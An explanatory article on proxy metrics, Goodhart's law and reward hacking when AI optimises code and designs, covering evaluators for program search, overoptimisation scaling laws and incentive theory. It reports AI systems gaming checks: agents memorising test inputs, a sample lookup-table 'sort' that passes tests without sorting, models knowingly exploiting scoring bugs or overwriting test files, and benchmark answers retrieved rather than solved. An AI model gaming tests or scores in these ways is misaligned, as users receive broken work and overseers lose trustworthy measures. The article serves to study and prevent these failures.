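# Choosing objectives and proxy metrics when AI optimises software and creative design

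## What is a proxy metric, and where is one used?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot measure directly, or that would take too much time or money to measure. AI development depends on proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the common ones: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passing tests for working code. AI systems now write software and produce images, web pages and advertisements, and some kind of score guides most of that work. People choose the score, and the system produces whatever raises it, which may not be what they had in mind.

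### A sorting function and three tests

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and supplies three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should come back as 1, 2, 3. The empty list should come back empty, and 5, 5, 1 should come back as 1, 5, 5. This Python program passes all three:

```python
def sort(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3], (): [], (5, 5, 1): [1, 5, 5]}
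    return answers.get(tuple(xs), xs)
```

It does no sorting. It looks up the three test inputs in a table of answers and hands back any other list unchanged.

The *intended goal* is what the developer wants, in this case a function that sorts any list in reasonable time without doing damage elsewhere on the machine. The developer did not state most of this. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's request as a lossy version of the user's intent, one that leaves out unstated requirements, assumed constraints and alternatives the user rejected without recording the decision. Three tests written from the request capture much less of that intent than the request does.

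The share of tests passed is the *proxy metric*, or proxy for short. It becomes an *objective* when someone sets up a process to raise it, for instance by telling the system to keep revising until all the tests pass. A proxy may never become an objective. For example, a team may log a program's running time for years without trying to lower it. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score. Here it is a few lines of code that run the function and compare answers, but it can also be a person or another model.

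The three tests are *visible tests* because the system can run them while it works. A careful developer also keeps some *held-out tests* that the system has no access to. Suppose there are ten held-out tests, and one uses a list that is already in order. The table program passes that one by luck and fails the other nine, so it scores 10% on the held-out tests, compared with 100% on the visible ones.

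*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on that subtraction. Coding agents (language models that edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until they judge the task done) receive a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. The held-out tests combine the same features, for example in a database query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the groups. The specification requires these combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets of tests. In a more extreme case than the sorting example, one of the "compilers" that the agents produced was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

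Held-out tests are still a proxy. A function that sorts short lists correctly and crashes on very long ones would probably pass both sets.

A *false accept* occurs when an evaluator passes a bad solution, as the three tests do with the table program. A *false reject* occurs when an evaluator fails a good solution. If the developer had mistyped the third answer as 1, 5, every correct sorting function would fail that test and score two out of three. A useless table program with the mistyped answer copied into it would score three out of three.

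### Four places where a proxy acts

In reinforcement learning, the proxy is the reward. The model generates answers, the evaluator scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says developers build the reward from human annotations, labels from other AI models, and programs that check answers. It counts a reward as misspecified if it does not rank outputs in the same order as the developers' true objective would, as with the mistyped test. Errors in a proxy have the widest effects when it is used in training, because the model retains what training reinforces and can repeat it later in other tasks for other users. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes the result on reasoning problems, where models satisfied an automatic checker without doing the reasoning the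 task required.

Program search uses the proxy to select programs and doesn't change the model. A language model proposes candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones seed the next proposals. Zhao and colleagues ran their agents inside three such outer loops. AIDE branches from the highest-scoring program so far. Autoresearch refines a single line of programs but always retains the candidate with the best visible score. Linear also refines one program but returns the last version, so the score guides the revisions but doesn't determine which version is kept. Under AIDE or Autoresearch, the table program displaces a genuine but unfinished sort that passes two of three tests. This can happen even if no program was written to exploit the tests, because if one of many proposed programs scores well by chance, the selection rule keeps it.

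A coding agent working alone also uses a proxy to decide when to stop. It edits the code, runs the visible tests, reads the failures and edits again until everything passes, then reports success. A false accept ends the work too early, while a false reject may lead the agent to keep changing correct code until it agrees with a faulty test. Sometimes there are no tests, and the agent grades its own progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) observes that research on reward functions has mostly ignored the stopping rule of long-running agents, although an agent that grades itself can mistake activity for progress just as a badly rewarded model can.

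Finally, people use proxies to choose between models and to decide what to improve. The proxy is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. These scores take effect more slowly, through purchases and research plans, but they can still mislead. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. The auditor is also a model, and its errors affect that figure, but a buyer who read the benchmark score as a measure of problem-solving would have considerably overestimated how many of the tasks the model had worked out itself.

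One test suite can fill several of these roles. If developers use the same kind of test to train a model, to decide when an agent should stop and to compare models, a gap in the tests goes unnoticed at every stage because nothing else measures what they omit.

The proxies in common use for software and design differ a great deal in what they omit.

| Proxy | What it observes | What it leaves out |
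|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether a program gives the expected result on chosen inputs | All other inputs; whether people can read and change the code |
| Running time | How long a program takes on one machine with given inputs | Whether the result is correct; memory use; other machines |
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes | Tasks unlike those in the set; how the system got its answers |
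| Rubric grade | How well a piece of work meets a written list of criteria, in a grader's view | Qualities that nobody listed; the grader's own mistakes |
| Predicted preference | Which output a model expects people to choose, given their past choices | Why people chose it; tastes missing from the data |
| Clicks | Whether a viewer clicked | Whether the viewer understood, was satisfied or came back |

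### Goodhart's law

Economists described the general problem well before AI researchers did. Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, wrote a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In it he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volume in 1976, credits the paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. McIntyre (2000), on a University of Cambridge page about the law, repeats the usual explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. If a central bank controls one measure of money, the activity it wanted to restrain may therefore move outside that measure.

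The best-known wording is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre credits this more general form to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who followed an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. It comes from her article *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart's version says only that a statistical relationship will *tend* to collapse, while the popular version covers any measure and allows no exceptions, which is probably too strong. Zhao and colleagues found that every model they tried could pass nearly all the visible tests, but more capable models did better on the held-out ones. The visible tests were a target for all of these models, yet how reliable a pass was depended on the model.

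Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that writers have used the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous, and offer a definition. Let G(s) be the true value of a state s, and M(s) the value of the metric in that state. The decision-maker does not know G well enough to act on it, and so accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal G and the proxy M collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, ranging from ordinary noise in the metric to manipulation by someone with other aims.

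In the sorting example, s is a program, M(s) is the number of visible tests it passes, and c is three. Nearly every program that a person writes in good faith and that passes three sensible tests does sort, so passing is decent evidence that such a program works. A search that accepts any program with M(s) = 3 draws from a much larger set, in which lookup tables are among the easiest programs to write.

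### Two uses of "reward hacking"

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the intended goal. Researchers disagree about whether it counts as reward hacking only if the system does it on purpose.

Many use "reward hacking" for any such result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and adds that the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. Rogero includes old cases in which simple learning programs found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, such as a boat that circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race. Zhao and colleagues go further and count any case where the pass rate is higher on visible tests than on held-out ones. This measure is easy to compute, but an agent that worked honestly and wrote features that fail in combination can get the same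 figure as one that memorised the tests.

In practice, others reserve the term for cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) considers whether a model might break the rules of a game because it misunderstands them, and offers two kinds of evidence against this. Some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning and dismissed the legitimate options before they cheated, and a model that cheated once almost always did so again. The written reasoning is the better evidence, because a player who had misunderstood a rule would also break it repeatedly.

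Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2022 that doesn't depend on intent, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates it. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies (rules for how an agent acts), A and B, such that A scores strictly higher than B on the proxy and strictly lower on the true reward. The suite with the mistyped answer is hackable, with the table program as A and a correct sort as B, even if no system ever writes the table program.

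Writers also disagree about the word "reward" in "reward hacking". Steven Byrnes, in *steve2152's shortform*, argues that the term requires a training reward, and that a model which lies or cheats while working for a user receives none. METR concedes this about its own evaluations in a footnote, but takes the cheating there as evidence of habits that training had reinforced. A LessWrong forum post, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, replies that this is only one possible cause and proposes two terms. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" occurs when training reinforces something the developers did not want, even something as harmless as overusing the word "genuinely". "Task gaming" is cheating on a task that a user has set. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly studies "deployment-time specification gaming" separately from training. The distinction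 matters because correcting a training reward will not stop task gaming that arose some other way.

The right fix also depends on what the system exploited. The table program obeys the scoring rules, so the fix is a better score, based on more tests or held-out ones. A different program might overwrite the test file so that every test passes. *AI Finds A Way* classes that kind of exploit as a fault in the environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The fix there is tighter constraints, such as a test file that the agent cannot edit. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) draws a similar distinction, using "specification gaming" for any case of meeting the letter of an objective but missing its intent, and "reward hacking" to emphasise exploiting the evaluator.

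### Designs without a right answer

Unlike most creative work, sorting has an agreed definition of a correct result. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, each at least as large as the one before. A short program can check any output against that definition, so a developer who suspects a false accept can test the function on more lists.

No test can determine whether a concert poster's layout is good. A program can confirm that the date appears, that no text runs off the edge and that the letters contrast with the background, but a poster can meet all these conditions and still be dull or wrong for the band. Beyond such checks, the evaluator has to be a person, a model judge (a language or vision model that grades using a rubric) or a preference model (which predicts people's choices from their past ones). People disagree about posters, and the same person may want something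 different for a different band. Held-out tests are also much less useful here, because a designer can only hold back a second set of opinions, and if those differ from the first, it is often unclear which set was wrong.

A fault can also lie in a body of work as a whole rather than in any one piece. OpenAI once trained a model with a reward model intended to give it a "Nerdy" personality. As Rogero recounts it, replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures scored higher than comparable replies that did not. The trained models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used those outputs to train further models, until several versions of ChatGPT seemed to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. A reader might well enjoy a single reply that mentions a goblin, and it is not an error in the way that an unsorted list is. The problem was how often such replies appeared, which an evaluator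 cannot measure if it scores one reply at a time.

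## Why do proxies fail under optimisation?

A proxy that tracks the intended goal well in ordinary work can still mislead once a system searches for high scores. The search favours high scores whether they come from real quality, luck in the measurement or a fault in the evaluator. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate their four variants of Goodhart's law with wind speeds, school tests and cobras, but each variant has an equivalent in software or design.

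### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a team times 50 versions of a program once each and keeps the fastest. The winner is probably fast, but it was probably also timed when little else was running on the machine, so it will usually be slower next time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was too simple from the start. A preference model trained on ordinary posters might learn that bigger headlines are easier to read, and a search against that model could produce a poster whose headline leaves no room for anything else. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Among programs that take several seconds, a shorter running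 time usually means a better algorithm, but a program that finishes a long computation almost instantly has probably skipped it.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the metric breaks the link that made it informative. Careful teams tend to write many tests and release fewer bugs, so test coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests execute) may predict reliability. If a manager tells a coding agent to raise coverage, the agent can add tests that execute every line but check nothing. Coverage then rises without the care that used to accompany it, even if the team measures coverage perfectly.

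*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with different goals. A company that sells a coding tool knows that buyers compare benchmark scores, and may tune its model to the benchmark. An incentive can also create the problem, as when a firm pays contractors for each bug they fix and some plant bugs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The variants overlap because the other party may exploit any of the other mechanisms. The lookup table that passed three sorting tests is an extremal failure if a blind search finds it, and also an adversarial one if an agent with aims of its own wrote it to get past the tests.

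### What noise costs

In a simple regressional case, a candidate's score is M = G + E, where G is its true value and E is the measurement error. Suppose G and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because G and E have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so a candidate that scores m has an expected true value of m/2.

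The scores have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The candidate with the best score out of 100 therefore scores about 3.5 on average but has a G of only about 1.8. A developer who could see G directly would have found a candidate with a G of about 2.5.

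*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general formula. If the goal G and the error E are normally distributed with means of zero, the expected true value is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)). When the error has a ninth of the variance of the goal, the highest-scoring option has an expected true value of 90% of its score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because the developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount each score. The discount corrects the forecast, but if every score is equally noisy, it doesn't change which option ranks first, since they all shrink by the same factor. It matters more when some scores are less reliable than others, for instance when five people have rated one page layout and 500 have rated another.

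Noise of this kind makes search less efficient but not harmful. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so the top-scoring candidate out of 5,000 has an average value of about 2.6, which is higher than the average for the top scorer out of 100.

### Why more search can make the result worse

Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 breaks the evaluator and gets the top score regardless of its quality. The selection rule will choose such a candidate whenever one is present. The chance that n independent candidates include at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 100 candidates and 99.3% for 5,000.

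The table below adds these exploits to the noise example. Each candidate that breaks the evaluator has an assumed true value of 0, the same as an average candidate.

| Candidates | Best honest score | True value of that candidate | Chance that an exploit is present | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63.2% | 0.8 |
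| 5,000 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

The expected result peaks between 100 and 200 candidates. Beyond that, more candidates still improve the best honest program a little, but the added risk that an exploit displaces it outweighs the gain. The winning score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score would think the search was still working. If the exploit does damage and is worth −1, the winner of a 5,000-candidate search is worth about −1 on average, which is worse than picking a candidate at random.

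The one-in-1,000 figure is arbitrary, and real candidates are not independent. In program search, later proposals build on exploits that score well, so an exploit can spread. An agent that reads the evaluator's code may also find a fault much faster than it would by chance.

The same reversal can occur without a distinct exploit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the metric as the goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are much more common than huge true values, and the metric and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores. How often the evaluator makes very large errors may therefore matter more than its typical accuracy.

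### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues tested whether learned preference models produce this rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which they kept 10% for validation. They used the rest to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against those proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

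They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

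The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on searches of up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score as the regressional part of the loss. Normal noise alone could not make the gold score fall, so the paper attributes most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy model may learn to favour length without limit, and the search then produces answers well past the point where extra length helps.

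Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped, although proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the optimised model larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping early in these experiments, though this result may depend on the training settings.

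Gao and colleagues got these results with GPT-3-era models, using a model instead of people to judge outputs. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that are.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

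Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is now the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy. They derive this from a model in which true rewards are independent normal draws. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula fit the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

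Because of the logarithm, even a large increase in data helps only modestly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 35%. For best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, the formula suggests that the number of candidates should grow no faster than roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The experiments still use a model as the gold standard, so they do not show how far people would agree with it.

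### Spending what nobody measures

A proxy can also fail without noise or an exploit, because it leaves something out. Economists have studied this problem in how people are paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

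In the model, an agent divides attention between two tasks, and the burden on the agent depends only on the total. The employer can measure only one of the tasks. Any bonus for the measured task makes it the better use of every hour, so the agent spends no time on the other. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. This result holds only if the agent is willing to do some work without a bonus.

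The conclusion can reverse if the two tasks help each other. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus rate has the same sign as B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task. The bonus should shrink when the tasks compete, because C₁₂ is positive, and grow when they are complements, because C₁₂ is negative. Speed and readability in a program can compete or be complements. Removing duplicated work often improves both, while hand-tuning code for one processor usually makes it harder to read.

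A coding agent earns no wage, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar result without assuming that agents dislike effort. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world but writes a proxy that mentions only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. If an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured attribute and score higher. The system can therefore settle only where every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum.

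One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the others, for a total utility of about 14.1. In a simulation of this system that started with high diversity and well-being, total utility rose for a while before it fell.

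Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that total utility can eventually fall below any chosen level. This requires that pushing far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, typically because of diminishing returns, and that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough to do serious harm. The system must also keep optimising a proxy that nobody revises. These conditions do not always hold in software. A first draft of a program often contains waste that an agent can remove without giving up anything else.

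### Can a proxy be unhackable?

A developer may want a simplified proxy that can be optimised without ever making the true objective worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if it never reverses the true order of two permitted policies. Such a proxy can still ignore some differences between policies by scoring them as equal.

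In one example, a robot cleans three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

Their main theorem shows that an unhackable proxy cannot usefully simplify the true reward when the permitted policies include a whole region of policy space, in which every small change to a policy's action probabilities is also permitted. The set of all policies contains such a region, so any unhackable proxy on that set must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value.

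Randomness causes the difficulty. A broken sort might be worth 0, a slow sort 1 and a fast sort 3. A test that gives the broken sort 0 and both working sorts 1 never ranks two of these programs the wrong way round. But a policy that delivers the fast sort half the time and the broken sort otherwise has an expected true value of 1.5 and an expected test score of 0.5. Always delivering the slow sort gives 1 on both, so the test ranks it above a policy with a higher true value. The theorem still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible are considered, but it doesn't hold for a finite set of policies. For any finite set that contains at least two policies with different behaviour, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

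Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict, since optimisation may never exploit a hackable proxy in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before optimisation. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict. A search that captures only half of its apparent gain is not reward hacking by this standard, because the true reward still improves.

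### When is a proxy safe enough?

Optimising lightly is the most general protection. In the exploit example, choosing from 100 candidates captured most of the available benefit at a fairly low risk. If exploits occur at a rate q, the number of candidates should stay well below 1/q. However, developers rarely know q, and it may rise as models improve. They can check the winner at several search sizes with a measure that takes more work, such as held-out tests or human review, and stop enlarging the search when that measure stops improving.

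A small error also helps, but only if it is small for every candidate the search can reach. If the score is always within δ of the true value, the true value of the highest-scoring candidate is at most 2δ below that of the best candidate available. A small average error gives no such guarantee. In the exploit example, even if the evaluator scored the other 999 candidates in every 1,000 perfectly, a search through 5,000 would still pick an exploit 99.3% of the time.

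Some proxies are bounds on the goal. Suppose a tool proves an upper limit on the number of steps a program can take, and a search looks for programs with a lower limit. The real worst case might rise from 10 steps to 40 while the proven limit falls from 100 to 50, so the proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But if the proof tool is sound, the resulting program will never take more than 50 steps, however long the search runs.

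A limit protects only the quality it measures, and the program may become unreadable as developers tighten it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, the proxy becomes safe if the system must hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Developers can do part of this by fixing a memory limit or forbidding changes to other files, but only for qualities they have thought to protect. The paper's other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly to cover whatever people currently care about most, and to let the system make only small changes between revisions. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and people notice what is deteriorating before the next revision.

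## How is an objective written for automated program search?

A program search scores hundreds or thousands of candidates without human review, so the proxy has to be written as code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts from a problem description, an initial program and an evaluator that returns a score (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user typically provides the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, although a language model can draft one.

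Writing the evaluator can take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. They spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring methods that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Where the score acts in the loop

Each round starts with a prompt containing the problem description, an earlier program to improve (the parent) and usually a few other programs as inspiration, often with their scores. A language model then edits the parent or writes a new program, and the evaluator runs the result and scores it. An archive stores the program, and a selection rule picks the parents for later rounds. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this last step as an evolutionary algorithm inside the program database.

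The score can therefore affect both which programs appear in the prompt and the numbers printed beside them. Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) separated these two effects on five tasks in *DeltaEvolve*. When they hid the scores from the model but still showed it the best programs, results barely changed. On one of the tasks, black-box optimisation, the final score went from 2.64 to 2.58. When they showed the scores but picked the earlier programs at random, it fell to 1.43. The other tasks followed the same pattern, so the objective seems to work mainly through selection. An exploit can therefore spread even if the model never sees a score.

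*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, UC Berkeley, 2025) compares three open-source frameworks that arrange this loop differently. All three divide the programs into several populations that evolve separately, and keep some programs for variety as well as for their scores. OpenEvolve, which re-implements AlphaEvolve, runs the full evaluation on every candidate and has no separate check for correctness. GEPA first requires a candidate to improve on a small batch of test cases. It also chooses parents that do well on different cases, so a program with a mediocre average can survive if it handles one hard case best. ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs as parents and favours novel ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar rule in AlphaEvolve, which returns only correct, top-scoring programs to the database.

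### Hard constraints or penalties

A program can be very fast but wrong, so a speed score needs a safeguard for correctness. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the company's guide to AlphaEvolve, recommends a hard gate that gives any wrong or infeasible candidate a failure score, however fast or cheap it is. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* puts validation and verification before any quality scoring.

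One way to enforce a limit is to subtract a penalty, weighted by some number w, for each violation. Suppose a program may use 8 GB of memory, and each millisecond it saves is worth one point. A candidate uses 10 GB and saves 30 milliseconds. If w is 10 points per extra gigabyte, the candidate earns 30 points minus a penalty of 20, so it beats a program that respects the limit but saves no time. It loses to that program only when w is above 15. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists this as a known risk and advises a much larger penalty. If that fails, it suggests adding to the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever they score. This addition is probably the weaker remedy, because the selection rule will still favour any violation that gets through.

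Gates can throw away programs that are nearly right, so Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero. Later rounds can then reuse their good parts. In one of their tests, OpenEvolve repaired a program that had timed out after 600 seconds. The repaired version ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

These recommendations are compatible if every invalid program ranks below every valid one. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests a score such as −10,000 for a program that fails validation. A developer could add a few points for each test such a program passes, which would help the search recover from failures while still ranking them below valid programs.

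### One score from several measures

Suppose a search produces three programs that label photographs. The developer scores each as w × accuracy + (1 − w) × speed, where speed is 1/(1 + t) and t is the time in seconds.

| Program | Accuracy | Time | Speed | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.98 | 4 s | 0.20 | 0.59 | **0.82** |
| Balanced | 0.82 | 1 s | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
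| Quick | 0.70 | 0.25 s | 0.80 | **0.75** | 0.72 |

When accuracy and speed have equal weight, the quick program scores higher, even though it mislabels 30% of the photographs. The careful program takes 16 times as long and scores higher only when the weight on accuracy is above about 0.68.

The balanced program doesn't get the highest weighted score at any weight, although neither of the others beats it on both accuracy and speed. On a graph of the two measures, it lies slightly inside the straight line between the other programs, and a weighted sum cannot select such a point. A developer who wants it can use a constraint instead and ask for the fastest program with at least 80% accuracy.

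The unit of time also acts as a weight. If the developer enters t in milliseconds, every speed score is below 0.005, and the careful program scores higher even with equal weights. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends dividing each measure by its value for the initial program, so that they all start at 1. It also recommends sums over ratios, because a small change in a denominator can change the score a lot.

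Another option is to keep the *Pareto front*, which is the set of programs for which no other program is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All three photograph programs belong to it. AlphaEvolve can track a Pareto front if the evaluator returns several scores, but Google Cloud advises using no more than three to five. With more scores, almost every program is on the front, so the selection rule has little basis for choosing between them. The developer must still choose between speed and accuracy when picking the final program.

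A formula can also make a different trade-off from the one in its description. One of the Berkeley tasks reorders a database table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The score was 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05/(1 + runtime), where the hit rate measures this reuse. The runtime term can never exceed 0.05, so no speed-up can make up for a loss of more than about five percentage points of hit rate. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless call this score an equally weighted average.

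They did use equal weights in a task about balancing work across GPUs, but say they struggled to decide how much running time to trade for better balance. They suggest that future systems could show researchers pairs of solutions and infer the weights from their choices. Google Cloud already recommends a similar method when nobody can write a formula for the score. An expert repeatedly picks the better of two outputs, and a logistic regression fitted to those choices supplies the score. This regression is a small preference model and has the same weakness under a long search.

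### Smooth scores and noisy measurements

If most candidates fail, a pass/fail score cannot show which of them came close to passing. Google Cloud gives the example of a program that plays matches in a tournament. The evaluator can score the program as its number of wins plus w times the share of available points it scored. With w below 1, an extra win always outweighs any difference in points. With w = 3, a program with four wins and 90% of the points would score 6.7 and beat a program with five wins and 50% of the points, which would score 6.5.

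Finer scores help only if differences in score reflect real differences between programs. One Berkeley task simulated network traffic with random start times, so the same program could score differently on each run. GEPA, which compares candidates on small batches, rejected 89% to 97% of its proposals on that task. ShinkaEvolve periodically summarises what has worked, and some of its early summaries were based on chance results. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each program by the median of several evaluations and delaying such summaries.

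In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) show how noise can affect which program a search selects. They compared searches for programs that combine several language-model calls to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The searches judged candidates on three noisy evaluations, and the winners lost much of their apparent accuracy on a test set, which is an example of regressional Goodhart. All the winners did worse on the test set than a simple majority vote among several answers.

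Fixed random seeds give a program the same score every time, but a search can still overfit to those seeds. Google Cloud therefore recommends checking the winning programs on held-out data. More thorough evaluation slows the search, so Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation under about ten minutes, with a quick check for every candidate and the full evaluation only for promising ones.

### Ten tasks from computer systems research

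Cheng and colleagues tried the three frameworks on ten problems where researchers had a human design or another baseline to beat. They ran each framework for 100 iterations with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and repeated each experiment three times. A search took between one and eight hours and cost at most $30. Those figures exclude the hours or days researchers spent refining the prompts and evaluators.

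The table gives the best and worst of the six averages for each task, one average for each combination of framework and model.

| Task | Better score | Human baseline | Best average | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Higher | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.850 |
| Copying data between clouds (Cloudcast) | Lower | 626 | 690 | 955 |
| Balancing experts across GPUs | Higher | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
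| Placing models on shared GPUs (Prism) | Higher | 21.9 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| Reordering tables for a language model | Higher | 0.692 | 0.729 | 0.710 |
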